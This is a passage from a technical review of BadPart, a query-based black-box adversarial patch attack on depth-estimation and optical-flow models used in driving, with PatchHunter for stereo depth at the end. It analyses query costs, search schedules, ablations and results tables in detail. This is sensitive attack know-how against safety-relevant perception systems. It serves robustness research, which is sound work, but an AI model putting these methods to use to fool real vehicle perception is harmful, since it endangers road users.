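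The instructions that Cheng and colleagues published with their code suggest a possible explanation. The example command uses 20 patterns and a batch size of 5. The batch size matches the five validation images, but if the program also uses five training images per step, each step takes 20 × 5 + 5 + 5 = 110 queries. A million queries would then allow about 9,090 steps, which fits within the limit of 10,000 squares. But the pseudocode clearly uses one training image at a time, and the longer runs may instead have used a higher limit on squares.

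Other versions of the attack use a different number of queries per step. For a patch that works at any position, the attacker pastes it at three random positions in each step and averages the gradients estimated there. This takes at least 3 × 21 + 5 = 68 queries. Attacking a flow model takes up to three more, for black-patch references at the new positions. For a patch aimed at a single image, the training and validation sets both contain only that image, so a step takes 22 queries, or 21 if the attacker reuses the last validation score as the next reference.

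### How the squares shrink

The first squares cover 2.5 percent of the patch. For an 80 × 80 patch, that is 160 pixels, or a square between 12 and 13 pixels wide. The area halves after 100, 500, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000 squares, so the search makes coarse changes early on and refines the pattern later. It ends at 10,000 squares.

Torchattacks, a software library of adversarial attacks, contains a version of Square Attack that shrinks its squares on a much faster schedule. Their area halves nine times in 10,000 iterations, the first time after 10. By the thousandth iteration, the squares have a sixteenth of their starting area, while BadPart's have a quarter. Each BadPart iteration also uses far more queries, at least 26.

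The schedule depends on the number of squares visited, not queries, so a small query budget covers only part of it. The search tries 100 squares at random positions before it uses the error map. This takes at least 2,600 queries, so an attacker who stops sooner never uses the map. With 50,000 queries, the search can visit at most 1,923 squares, so their area never falls below 20 pixels.

The test patterns shrink on a separate schedule. ε is 0.1 × 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of squares so far that haven't produced a record. After about 750 such squares, ε is below 0.00000003, and adding it to a colour value above 0.5 no longer changes the value in the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. All test patterns then give the same score, so the scores can no longer guide the search. A run of 10,000 squares avoids this only if more than 92 percent of them produce a record.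 A long run therefore probably needs a lower limit on ε, which the pseudocode doesn't include.

### Choosing a place for the square

After the first 100 squares, the attacker favours parts of the patch where the model's error is already large. Cheng and colleagues treat these as the most vulnerable areas.

The attacker first smooths the error map by replacing the error at each pixel with the average over a surrounding square of the current size. This stops a single extreme pixel from dominating the choice. They then crop the map to the patch, divide it by its largest value, and apply the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. If mᵢ is the smoothed error at location i, the probability of placing the square's centre there is

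P(i) = exp(mᵢ/m_max) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/m_max)

Suppose three locations have errors of 60, 30 and 0 metres. Dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the exponential function turns these into weights of 2.72, 1.65 and 1. The attacker picks the first location about 51 percent of the time and the last about 19 percent. Without the division, the first location would be about ten trillion times as likely as the second, and the attacker would almost always pick it.

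When no error is negative, which is always true of the end-point errors used for optical flow, every value after the division lies between 0 and 1. The weights then lie between exp(0) = 1 and exp(1) = e, so the most likely location is at most 2.72 times as likely as the least likely one. The preference also weakens as the patch improves more evenly across locations. If the smoothed errors range from 80 to 90, the most likely location is only 12 percent more likely than the least likely.

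Depth errors have signs, so this limit doesn't always apply to depth models. If the patch makes one location look 10 metres farther away than the black patch does and another 10 metres closer, the values after division are 1 and −1, and the first location is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be sampled. If every location looks closer, the method favours the worse ones. Errors of −1 and −5 metres, divided by the maximum of −1, become 1 and 5, so the location with the −5 metre error is about 55 times as likely to be sampled. The paper describes the divided values as lying between 0 and 1, which is true only when no error is negative.

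Smoothing the map before cropping it also makes the attacker choose locations near the patch's edges less often, because the average there includes pixels outside the patch, where the error is usually smaller. Pixels at the edges are already changed less often because fewer possible squares cover them.

A large error shows where the patch has already worked, which may not be where another colour change would help most. If the predicted depth in an area is already near the model's maximum, the attack can't push it much further. The error map also describes the model's output, but the attacker has to change input pixels, and each output value depends on many of them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the error map is a useful guide.

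### Do squares make the search easier?

According to Cheng and colleagues, working on one square at a time limits the large search space of the whole patch. They chose squares because convolutional networks use square filters. Zhaoyi Liu, a co-author of the 2024 paper, writes in a blog post about it, *Adversarial Attack Causes Error Beyond Wrong Classification*, that random search is weak on these tasks because the search space is large and random search uses feedback poorly.

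The argument sounds convincing because the first square in an 80 × 80 patch has only 480 of the patch's 19,200 colour values. The analysis below, which is not from the paper, tests the argument for this patch size. As before, it assumes plain gradient estimation and a score that is nearly linear over small changes.

With 20 patterns, the formula for the cosine between an estimate and the true gradient gives √(20/499) ≈ 0.20 for the square, about six times the 0.03 for the whole patch. But 0.20 is the cosine with the square's own gradient. The estimate contains no information about the rest of the patch. If g is the gradient for the whole patch and g_S is the part inside the square, then

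cosine with g = (cosine with g_S) × ‖g_S‖/‖g‖

If the gradient is equally strong everywhere, the square holds 2.5 percent of its squared length, or √0.025 ≈ 0.16 of its length. The overall cosine is therefore 0.20 × 0.16 ≈ 0.03, the same as without squares. The estimate is better inside the square, but ignoring the gradient outside it cancels the benefit.

The same calculation for each stage of the schedule gives the following values.

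| Area being changed | Colour values | Cosine with that area's gradient | Share of the gradient's length, if evenly spread | Overall cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole patch | 19,200 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 160 pixels | 480 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 80 pixels | 240 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| 40 pixels | 120 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.030 |
| 20 pixels | 60 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| 10 pixels | 30 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
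| 5 pixels | 15 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.021 |

The smallest squares do worst because 20 random patterns are more than necessary. A 5-pixel square has 15 colour values, so changing them one at a time would give its exact gradient with 16 queries, including one for the unchanged patch.

### When the gradient is concentrated

A square gives a better overall direction only if it holds more than its share of the gradient. If the first square held 10 percent of the squared length instead of 2.5 percent, the overall cosine would double to about 0.06, and at 25 percent it would be about 0.10.

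Concentration helps only if the attacker finds the right squares. Suppose the patch consists of 40 separate squares and one of them contains the entire gradient. An attacker who picks one at random gets a cosine of 0.20 one time in 40 and zero otherwise. The average is 0.005, much lower than the 0.03 from testing patterns on the whole patch.

When no error is negative, the error map can improve these odds only slightly. Even if the important square had the largest possible advantage, the attacker would choose it 6.5 percent of the time, giving an average cosine of 0.013. More generally, error-guided sampling can raise the expected share of the squared gradient from 2.5 to at most 6.8 percent (2.5 × e), so the average cosine for squares of this size can't exceed about 0.05, however the gradient is spread.

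The rule for leaving a square may help more. The attacker keeps working on a square as long as each step beats the best result so far, so productive squares should get more steps. In the example with 40 squares, suppose the important square gets ten steps per visit and each of the others gets one. With the largest possible advantage from the error map, the average cosine over all steps rises to about 0.08. That is more than twice the value for the whole patch, but it requires the gradient to be concentrated in one square and stay there for ten steps.

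### What the linear analysis leaves out

The analysis measures only the direction of each step, but squares also change its length. Adam moves each colour value by roughly the learning rate, here 0.1, largely regardless of the gradient's size. If every value moves by 0.1, a step over the whole patch has length 0.1 × √19,200 ≈ 13.9, compared with about 2.2 for the first square.

If the score stayed linear over that distance, the longer whole-patch step would gain about six times as much as a square step for the same number of queries. But most of the movement is random, and on a curved score the harm from random movement grows roughly with the square of its length, so the whole-patch step could do about 40 times as much harm. Squares may therefore help mainly by keeping the random part of each step small. An attacker might get much of the same benefit by changing the whole patch with a lower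 learning rate.

Clipping, score adjustment and Adam's running averages of earlier estimates also change the direction of a step. If Adam is reset for each square, the first step moves every value by the full 0.1 and uses only the sign of its estimated gradient. With estimates this noisy, using only the sign lowers the cosine by about a fifth, both for a square and for the whole patch.

A direct test would compare the same attack with and without squares, using the best learning rate for each. Cheng and colleagues report no such test, and every variant in their component experiments uses squares.

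### Testing the components

In the component experiments, Cheng and colleagues switched three other parts on and off: error-guided sampling and the two steps of the score adjustment. In the table below, score normalisation is the first step, which divides by the largest score, and adaptive scaling is the second, which divides by the number of scores with the same sign. They tested six of the eight possible combinations, each with 300,000 queries.

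| Score normalisation | Adaptive scaling | Error-guided sampling | Monodepth2 (metres) | FlowNet2 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 38.41 | 6.90 |
| Yes | No | No | 41.96 | 8.75 |
| No | Yes | No | 43.86 | 3.39 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 52.28 | 4.89 |
| No | No | Yes | 54.88 | 15.19 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60.46 | 17.13 |

Error-guided sampling has the largest effect of any single component. On its own, it raises the error by 16.47 metres on Monodepth2 and more than doubles the error on FlowNet2. When added to the other two components, it raises the error by 8.18 metres on Monodepth2 and 12.24 pixels on FlowNet2.

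These gains are surprisingly large, at least on FlowNet2, where the method never makes one location more than 2.72 times as likely to be sampled as another. Small differences in where the search samples may add up over thousands of steps. The sampling also avoids the edges, which could help even if the error map were a poor guide to the best places inside the patch. A test that favoured the centre without using the error map would separate these two explanations.

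Adaptive scaling is harder to justify. It strengthens the attack on Monodepth2 in both available comparisons, raising the error by 5.45 metres on its own and by 10.32 metres when added to score normalisation. On FlowNet2 it weakens the attack in both, cutting the error from 6.90 to 3.39 pixels on its own and from 8.75 to 4.89 when added to normalisation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that each component plays a vital role, but the FlowNet2 results don't support this for adaptive scaling.

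The full method scores highest of the six combinations on both models. The two missing combinations pair error-guided sampling with only one of the score adjustments. Error-guided sampling with normalisation alone might do better than the full method on FlowNet2, given how adaptive scaling performed there.

Random variation between runs could also explain some of the differences. The table has one number per combination, with no repeated runs or error ranges. For the full attack on Monodepth2 with 300,000 queries, other tables in the paper give 66.21 and 74.71 metres, both for patches that cover 2 percent of the image. The 8.50-metre gap is slightly larger than the gain from error-guided sampling when the other components were on. The component table doesn't state its patch size, so its 60.46 metres may come from a different setting. The FlowNet2 figures vary less, with 17.13 pixels in the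 component table and 19.63 in both of the others.

### How soon to give up on a square

Cheng and colleagues also varied T₁ from 1 to 15. The attack worked best on both Monodepth2 and FlowNet2 when T₁ was 1, meaning the attacker moves on from a square after the first step that doesn't beat the best result so far. This fits the pseudocode, which keeps failed steps in the patch, so a higher T₁ lets more failed changes build up.

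However, T₁ also affects how quickly the squares shrink. With T₁ at 15, the search spends at least 15 × 26 = 390 queries on each square, so 300,000 queries cover at most 769 squares. Their area never falls below 40 pixels, while a search with T₁ at 1 can complete the schedule. The poor results for high values could therefore come from using large squares for too long. Testing each value with a schedule that shrinks the squares according to query count would separate the two effects.

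T₂ made little difference, except that setting it to 15 weakened the attack on FlowNet2. At 15, the test patterns stay large for longer, and large patterns measure the slope less accurately when the score is curved. FlowNet2 may need finer patterns than Monodepth2 for this reason, but the experiment did not measure how curved either model's score is.

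## What the attack achieved, and at what query cost

BadPart did nearly as much damage as a white-box attack on one depth model and about half as much on another. On two of the three flow models, it caused only a few percent of the white-box error. A universal patch needed tens of thousands of queries before it clearly did more damage than an unoptimised one.

### Seven models, three patch sizes

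Cheng and colleagues attacked four depth models (Monodepth2, DepthHints, SQLDepth and PlaneDepth) and three flow models (FlowNetC, FlowNet2 and PWC-Net). In the main experiments, they tested each patch at the centre of 100 KITTI scenes not used in the search.

The patches were 57, 80 and 100 pixels wide, which Cheng and colleagues equate with 1, 2 and 3 percent of the image. These percentages are correct for the six models that take images of 320 × 1024 pixels. But PlaneDepth takes images of 384 × 1280 pixels, and an 80-pixel patch covers only 1.3 percent of that. PlaneDepth's patches were either larger than stated or covered a smaller share of the image than stated.

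Each method ran until it stopped improving or had used a million queries. The table gives the highest error each reached with a 2 percent patch, in metres for depth and pixels for flow. Errors are averages over the patch area, relative to a black patch. The last column gives BadPart's error as a share of the white-box error.

| Model | GenAttack | HardBeat | Patch-RS | BadPart | White-box | BadPart's share |
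|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 (m) | 0.01 | 19.64 | 78.47 | 89.75 | 90.99 | 99% |
| DepthHints (m) | 0.76 | 3.92 | 55.34 | 70.38 | 90.15 | 78% |
| SQLDepth (m) | 0.43 | 0.16 | 39.89 | 54.14 | 61.05 | 89% |
| PlaneDepth (m) | 1.71 | 1.07 | 7.67 | 46.85 | 90.24 | 52% |
| FlowNetC (px) | 4.08 | 3.55 | 447.60 | 1,212.13 | 3,585.12 | 34% |
| FlowNet2 (px) | 1.65 | 7.31 | 1.77 | 32.42 | 725.30 | 4% |
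| PWC-Net (px) | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 5.26 | 149.30 | 4% |

BadPart caused the highest error of the four black-box methods on every model and at all three patch sizes. Patch-RS, the random search, usually came second, and GenAttack, the genetic search, had almost no effect. GenAttack's depth scores may have the wrong sign, since the 0.76 and 0.43 metres for DepthHints and SQLDepth appear as −0.76 and −0.43 in a separate table of results after 300,000 queries. If the minus signs are right, GenAttack's patches made the area look slightly closer than the black patch did.

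BadPart isn't necessarily a stronger attack than the 2022 white-box patch, although its figure for Monodepth2 is much higher (89.75 metres against 16.84). The 2022 figure is an average over a whole car, most of which the patch left uncovered, and that patch also had to look like rust or dirt.

### The ceiling on depth errors

White-box errors on Monodepth2, DepthHints and PlaneDepth hardly depend on patch size. Eight of the nine scores for these models, each tested at three sizes, lie between 89.23 and 91.38 metres. This suggests the models were close to the largest depth they can output. Cheng and colleagues don't state a maximum, but a limit of 100 metres would produce this pattern if the models placed the black patch about 10 metres away. SQLDepth levels off lower, at about 61 metres.

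When scores have a ceiling, weaker attacks can catch up once stronger ones reach it, so the methods look more alike than they are. With the 3 percent patch on Monodepth2, random search (Patch-RS) reached 89.02 metres, BadPart 91.11 and the white-box attack, which uses exact gradients, 91.38. Because even random search came within 3 percent of the white-box score, the near-tie at the top is weak evidence about the quality of BadPart's gradient estimates on this model.

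The ceiling also affects how much later queries increase the error. Between 400,000 and 800,000 queries, BadPart's error with a 2 percent patch rose by only 8 metres on Monodepth2, from 81.10 to 89.32. On DepthHints, which was further from its limit, it rose by 18 metres, from 42.83 to 60.68.

The white-box attack, which uses exact gradients, moved PlaneDepth's estimate by 90.24 metres, about as far as Monodepth2's, so PlaneDepth is no more robust to patches in general. But BadPart moved it by only 46.85 metres, and Patch-RS by 7.67. For some reason, PlaneDepth's outputs are less useful for guiding a query-based search. The gap between BadPart and the white-box attack was much smaller with the 3 percent patch, where they reached 80.07 and 82.62 metres.

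Cheng and colleagues report only averages, so their figure of 46.85 metres could mean a shift of about 47 metres in every scene, or of 90 metres in half of the scenes and almost nothing in the rest. The two cases would have very different consequences for anyone relying on the model.

### Optical flow has no comparable ceiling

BadPart's average error on FlowNetC is 1,212 pixels, which exceeds the image's diagonal of about 1,073 pixels. A flow vector that long ends outside the image wherever it starts. The attack has clearly broken the model's output inside the patch, but software that uses the flow could easily recognise such values as impossible and discard them, so a smaller, more plausible error might do more harm.

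Schrodi and colleagues drew a striped disc without using any queries, and it also caused large errors in FlowNetC. Cheng and colleagues didn't include this disc as a baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the 1,212-pixel error an attacker could have caused without queries.

PWC-Net is at the other extreme, with an error of 5.26 pixels, about half a percent of the image's width. Part of that error is probably not due to optimisation, since any patch that changes the flow at all gets a positive score, and the other three black-box methods all scored between 1.66 and 1.90. BadPart's gain over an ineffective patch may be only 3 or 4 pixels.

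The white-box score of 149.30 shows that PWC-Net can still make large errors inside a patch, which fits the local damage that Ranjan and colleagues observed. BadPart didn't find the patterns that exact gradients can find.

The size of that gap is uncertain, however, because the white-box scores for flow vary widely between patch sizes.

| Model | Method | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
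| FlowNet2 | BadPart | 30.72 | 32.42 | 27.82 |
| FlowNet2 | White-box | 55.81 | 725.30 | 194.40 |
| PWC-Net | BadPart | 4.87 | 5.26 | 5.32 |
| PWC-Net | White-box | 53.68 | 149.30 | 55.31 |

On FlowNet2, BadPart reached 4 percent of the white-box error with the 2 percent patch and 55 percent with the 1 percent patch, although its own error was almost the same in both cases. On PWC-Net, it reached about 4 percent of the white-box error with the middle patch size and 9 to 10 percent with the other two. There is no obvious reason for the white-box error to peak at the middle size, since a larger patch gives the attack more pixels to change. The white-box optimisation may have found a much better local optimum in some runs than in others.

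### What a small budget achieves

The main scores come from runs of up to a million queries. With smaller query budgets, Cheng and colleagues tested universal patches and patches optimised for one image, at the 2 percent size. Dashes mark budgets for which they give no comparable figure.

| Queries | Monodepth2, universal (m) | Monodepth2, single image (m) | FlowNet2, universal (px) | FlowNet2, single image (px) |
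|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.92 | 3.20 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| 5,000 | 2.03 | 6.10 | 2.27 | 7.55 |
| 10,000 | 2.39 | 9.06 | 2.27 | 13.14 |
| 20,000 | 5.52 | 13.30 | 2.62 | 30.10 |
| 30,000 | 12.30 | 24.24 | 2.85 | 41.56 |
| 50,000 | 19.44 | 50.95 | – | 53.66 |
| 100,000 | 28.40 | 76.89 | – | 67.95 |
| 300,000 | 66.21 | – | 19.63 | – |

The universal patch made almost no progress on Monodepth2 in the first 10,000 queries. At 26 queries per step, 1,000 queries allow only 38 steps, and each step slightly changes the colours in a small square. The patch is then still close to its starting stripes, so the first 2 metres of error probably reflect the difference between a striped patch and a black one. Random colours had a similar effect on Monodepth2 in simulator tests by Zheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues report no score for the unoptimised stripes, so it's unclear how much of the error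 at small budgets comes from the search.

Another attack on Monodepth2, Square Attack, also had little effect with few queries. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), it caused an average depth error of 0.924 metres after 5,000 queries. It isn't a patch attack, so the result isn't directly comparable with BadPart's 2.03 metres.

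Single-image patches improved much faster than the universal patch. On Monodepth2, a single-image patch caused 76.89 metres of error after 100,000 queries, a level the universal patch reached only between 300,000 and 400,000 queries. The difference was even greater on FlowNet2, where a single-image patch caused 30.10 pixels of error after 20,000 queries, close to the 32.42 pixels that the universal patch reached in its full run. By 100,000 queries, the single-image patch had reached more than twice that error. Much of the difficulty on FlowNet2 therefore lies in finding one pattern that works across many scenes.

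Cheng and colleagues describe these tests as attacks on a single image and don't say how many times they ran each one. If each column comes from only one scene, an easier or harder scene could change the figures considerably.

The BadPart paper also compares its attack with two older single-image attacks designed for classifiers. HPA, from 2016, uses the classifier's raw output scores, which were replaced here with depth or flow values. Adv-watermark, from 2020, changes only the position and transparency of a watermark. After 100,000 queries on Monodepth2, HPA had caused an error of 1.60 metres and Adv-watermark 2.18, compared with BadPart's 76.89. Adv-watermark has so few values to adjust that its score barely changed after the start. The comparison leaves out Patch-RS, which would have been a harder test because Croce and colleagues also designed it for single images and it usually came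 second in the universal tests.

### Is 50,000 queries a lot?

Cheng and colleagues argue that 50,000 queries, enough to cause about 19 metres of depth error on Monodepth2, is a reasonable number. They compare their attack with HardBeat, which they say achieves a success rate above 80 percent on CIFAR-10 with as many queries. That figure can't apply to CIFAR-10 as a whole, because HardBeat's success rate exceeded 50 percent on only 25 of the 90 class pairs. A depth error in metres also can't be converted to a success rate, so the comparison shows at most that both attacks work with query counts of the same order of magnitude.

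Time is a more practical measure than the number of queries. On a service that accepts one query per second, 50,000 queries take about 14 hours and a million take 11.6 days.

An attacker with a copy of the model on their own machine can work much faster. Cheng and colleagues ran 300,000 queries on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card in half an hour against Monodepth2, DepthHints or FlowNetC, or about 167 per second. The same number took an hour against FlowNet2, two hours against PWC-Net, and four hours each against PlaneDepth and SQLDepth. At the slowest rate, a million queries would take about 13 hours.

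### Patches that work at any position

Cheng and colleagues also tested the version of the attack that averages gradients over several positions. They placed its patches at 100 random positions. The table compares these patches with the centre-only ones on DepthHints and FlowNetC. The centre-only figures in the last row are the maximum scores from the main experiments.

| Queries | DepthHints, centre (m) | DepthHints, random (m) | FlowNetC, centre (px) | FlowNetC, random (px) |
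|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.80 | 2.85 | 165.55 | 4.96 |
| 200,000 | 30.86 | 20.99 | 492.20 | 128.39 |
| 400,000 | 42.83 | 33.15 | 742.82 | 315.30 |
| 800,000 | 60.68 | 42.63 | 1,132.28 | 447.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 70.38 | 46.56 | 1,212.13 | 483.54 |

With a million queries, the any-position patch caused about two-thirds as much error as the centre-only patch on DepthHints and 40 percent as much on FlowNetC. With 50,000 queries, it had hardly any effect on either model.

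Some of this loss arises because each any-position step takes more queries. If a step takes at least 68, a million queries allow fewer than 15,000 steps. The centre-only search completes that many by about 380,000 queries, when its error on DepthHints is roughly 42 metres. For the same number of steps, the any-position patch therefore did at least as well as the centre-only patch on DepthHints, but it was still well behind on FlowNetC.

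These tests varied only the patch's position. Its size and orientation stayed the same, whereas a poster beside a road grows in the image as a car approaches.

### Patches made and tested on different datasets

An attacker may not have images like those used to train the target model. To test whether that matters, Cheng and colleagues made 2 percent patches with nuScenes images and used them against models trained on KITTI.

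| Queries | Monodepth2, KITTI patch (m) | Monodepth2, nuScenes patch (m) | FlowNetC, KITTI patch (px) | FlowNetC, nuScenes patch (px) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 19.44 | 28.57 | 165.55 | 149.40 |
| 100,000 | 28.40 | 42.54 | 270.41 | 208.65 |
| 200,000 | 45.21 | 65.09 | 492.20 | 313.98 |
| 300,000 | 66.21 | 78.38 | 695.50 | 503.94 |

An attacker doesn't need the model's own training images. On Monodepth2, the nuScenes patches caused 9 to 20 metres more error than the KITTI ones. This may be because the nuScenes images are more varied, or it may only be variation between runs. On FlowNetC, the nuScenes patches did 10 to 36 percent less damage than the KITTI ones.

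Cheng and colleagues also used 20 random nuScenes images to test patches made on KITTI. The errors were close to those on KITTI. After 800,000 queries, Monodepth2's error was 85.95 metres on nuScenes and 89.32 metres on KITTI, while DepthHints' error was 66.03 metres on nuScenes and 60.68 metres on KITTI. FlowNetC's errors on the two datasets differed by less than 2 percent at every query budget tested.

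The team concludes that the attack is "dataset-agnostic", but both datasets consist of street scenes filmed from a car. The experiment also used the same model, patch size and position throughout, so it doesn't show that a patch made for one model works on another. In their code instructions, Cheng and colleagues tell users to evaluate a patch on the model it was made for.

### The Google portrait test

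The most realistic target was a Google model that estimates depth in portrait photographs. Cheng and colleagues used ten portraits of 256 × 192 pixels and a 31 × 31 patch, which covers about 2 percent of the image. This time, they tried to make the patch look closer. After 50,000 queries, which took less than four hours, the average predicted depth of the patch area fell by 43.5 percent, from 0.431 to 0.243 centimetres.

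This is good evidence that the method works on a model the team neither trained nor chose for its published architecture. The centimetre values can't be real distances, though, because they would put the camera less than half a centimetre from the person in the portrait. They are probably relative depths. A relative depth scale can have an arbitrary zero point, and if this one does, the percentage depends on where that zero lies. For example, adding 1 to both values would turn the same change into a fall of about 13 percent.

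Cheng and colleagues describe the ten portraits as their training set and report no results on other portraits. They also didn't run the other black-box methods on this model. The test therefore shows that BadPart can change the model's output, but not whether the patch works on new faces or whether random search would have done as well.

It's also unclear how closely the test resembled an attack on a live service. In the code that Cheng and colleagues released, the attack queries a copy of Google's model running on the user's own computer. If the published test worked the same way, it was still a black-box attack, because the search used only the model's outputs, but there was no operator who could limit or monitor the queries.

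### Random search after 300,000 queries

Cheng and colleagues claim in the published paper's abstract that BadPart beats the three baselines in both attack performance and efficiency. The results after 300,000 queries mostly support this. The next table compares BadPart with Patch-RS after that many queries.

| Model | Patch-RS, 1% | BadPart, 1% | Patch-RS, 2% | BadPart, 2% | Patch-RS, 3% | BadPart, 3% |
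|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 (m) | 36.29 | 20.37 | 57.72 | 66.21 | 77.33 | 81.98 |
| DepthHints (m) | 1.63 | 39.11 | 5.65 | 38.54 | 40.24 | 42.40 |
| SQLDepth (m) | 3.89 | 36.28 | 15.31 | 41.39 | 8.17 | 42.31 |
| PlaneDepth (m) | 0.83 | 17.19 | 0.99 | 21.03 | 2.47 | 19.39 |
| FlowNetC (px) | 5.24 | 463.30 | 347.10 | 695.50 | 304.70 | 455.60 |
| FlowNet2 (px) | 2.64 | 18.75 | 1.77 | 19.63 | 2.96 | 11.05 |
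| PWC-Net (px) | 2.35 | 3.69 | 1.66 | 3.81 | 1.44 | 2.96 |

BadPart had the higher error in 20 of the 21 cases. The exception was the smallest patch on Monodepth2, where Patch-RS, a random search attack, caused 36.29 metres of error after 300,000 queries and BadPart caused only 20.37. BadPart overtook it later, with a final error of 79.29 metres compared with 56.83 for Patch-RS.

Cheng and colleagues' efficiency graphs for the 2 percent patch cover DepthHints, PlaneDepth, FlowNetC and FlowNet2. They omit Monodepth2, the model on which Patch-RS does best relative to BadPart. On FlowNet2, HardBeat was ahead until about 120,000 queries. With the 3 percent patch, it was still close behind at 300,000 queries, with 10.31 pixels compared with BadPart's 11.05.

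For most of the depth models, BadPart's lead over the random-search attack Patch-RS is larger in the table than in the final scores. On DepthHints with a 2 percent patch, the error BadPart caused was nearly seven times that of Patch-RS after 300,000 queries, but only 1.3 times as large by the end of the full runs. On SQLDepth, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.4. Random search eventually finds damaging patches for these models too, so BadPart's main advantage is that it finds them sooner, which matters when queries are limited.

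### One number per experiment

Cheng and colleagues report no error ranges or repeated runs for either the main results or the component experiments. The attack generates its starting stripes and every test pattern at random, so two runs will give different patches. MohajerAnsari and colleagues repeated selected settings with different seeds in their 2026 study of patches against detectors.

BadPart's published scores give a rough idea of how much results vary. The paper reports two scores for a 2 percent patch on Monodepth2 after 300,000 queries, 66.21 and 74.71 metres. The 8.50-metre difference is almost the same as BadPart's 8.49-metre lead over Patch-RS in that setting, so the lead could be due to chance. So could its smaller leads with the 3 percent patch on Monodepth2 and DepthHints.

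The largest gaps are much less likely to be due to chance. On PlaneDepth, BadPart's 2 percent patch caused an error of 21.03 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for the other attack's patch. On FlowNetC, the 1 percent patches caused errors of 463.30 pixels for BadPart and 5.24 pixels for the other attack. BadPart also did better on models with very different designs, which a few lucky runs wouldn't explain.

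The comparison also depends on how well Cheng and colleagues adapted the other methods. They ran all of them on the same models and images, which was better than copying scores from earlier papers. *STROKE* (2026), a recent attack on image classifiers, uses both kinds of comparison and labels them separately. Its own reruns use the same images, hardware and rules for counting queries. Cheng and colleagues give few details of how they adapted and tuned the baselines. Patch-RS's results depend on how many images the search uses to judge each change, because using more images makes each decision more reliable but leaves fewer queries for trying other changes. HardBeat's results depend on whether the adapted version uses the size of each change in depth or, like the original, only +1 and −1.

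### Errors outside the patch

BadPart's scores include only the pixels inside the patch. Zhaoyi Liu notes in *Adversarial Attack Causes Error Beyond Wrong Classification* that the error can spread further. In *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), a patch disguised as a manhole cover disturbed a depth model's output over a region 239 percent of the patch's size, even though the optimisation had targeted only the patch area. BadPart's scores may therefore understate the total damage.

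The BadPart results also don't show whether the damage would matter to a driving system. The system needs the distance to a car or a wall, and an 80-pixel patch may cover only part of either. Unlike the 2022 study with the BMW, the BadPart evaluation doesn't measure the error over a whole object or check whether a detector still finds it. A patch that looks 90 metres further away could make a detector miss the object behind it, or it could look like a hole in an object that the detector still finds.

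### Newer models

The flow models were already old when the 2024 paper appeared. FlowNetC dates from 2015, FlowNet2 from 2017 and PWC-Net from 2018. Cheng and colleagues say their seven targets include both popular and state-of-the-art models, which is reasonable for depth, where PlaneDepth and SQLDepth were recent. But for flow, *Detection Defenses* (2023) had already named RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer as the state of the art and optimised patches against all three, though not through queries alone.

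The choice of flow models matters because BadPart's results differ so much between them. It did by far the most damage to FlowNetC, which has the narrow receptive field that Schrodi and colleagues identified as a weakness. RAFT's receptive field is much wider, so BadPart's effect on it might be closer to the 5 pixels it achieved on PWC-Net than to the 1,212 on FlowNetC, though this would need testing.

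As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of BadPart, and no one appears to have tested it on RAFT-type flow models or Depth Anything. The closest later experiments used light instead of patches. Kusakabe and colleagues misled a small version of Depth Anything v2 with projected patterns. In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disrupted both RAFT and PWC-Net with infrared lamps. Both teams searched using only the models' outputs, so query-based attacks can work on newer architectures. But they measured success differently and did not run BadPart, so their results can't show how its patches would perform on these models.

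## Searching visual patterns or projected light instead of patch pixels

BadPart adjusts thousands of colour values, and Cheng and colleagues tested its patches only on digital images. In 2025, one team replaced the colour values with a short list of visual attributes, and another tested every candidate on a real scene with a projector and a camera.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PatchHunter, an attribute search that targets stereo depth models, which use two cameras instead of one.

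### Depth from two cameras

A stereo model takes images from two cameras mounted side by side and finds where each point in one image appears in the other. The horizontal shift between the two positions, in pixels, is the disparity d. The depth z follows from geometry:

z = f × b / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the cameras. For the simulated cameras in the PatchHunter tests, b is 0.54 metres and f is calculated to be 640 pixels, so f × b is about 346. A surface 10 metres away then has a disparity of about 35 pixels, and a surface 5 metres away has a disparity of about 69 pixels.

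Most stereo models extract features from both images, score how well each pixel matches at every possible disparity, smooth those scores over the surrounding area, and then convert them into one disparity per pixel.

Liu and colleagues score a patch by the share of its pixels with a disparity error above both 3 pixels and 5 percent of the true disparity, the same thresholds as KITTI's flow benchmark. The score doesn't measure how large the errors are beyond these thresholds. With the simulated cameras, a 3-pixel error makes a surface 10 metres away appear only about 11 metres away. A patch could therefore score 0.9 whether the depth estimates for most of its pixels are off by one metre or by fifty.

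### A list of patterns instead of pixels

PatchHunter describes every patch by nine attributes.

| Attribute | Options |
|---|---|
| Shape | rectangle, circle |
| Cut-outs | none, sparse, dense |
| Repeated blocks | yes, no |
| Brightness | low, normal, high |
| Colours | nine pairs, such as black and white |
| Texture | nine types, such as solid, stripes, chessboard or leopard print |
| Texture frequency | low, high |
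| Orientation | eight directions |
| Blur | none, slight, heavy |

These options give 139,968 combinations, but many are duplicates because a solid colour looks the same at any texture frequency. Removing the duplicates leaves about 44,000. The cut-outs are square holes that show the scene behind the patch. Dense cut-outs are 15 pixels wide and 15 pixels apart.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the scores of its own choices. A small neural network assigns a probability to each option and selects one per attribute. The attacker generates the patch, pastes it into randomly chosen stereo pairs and queries the depth model. The reward is the share of pixels whose depth the model gets wrong.

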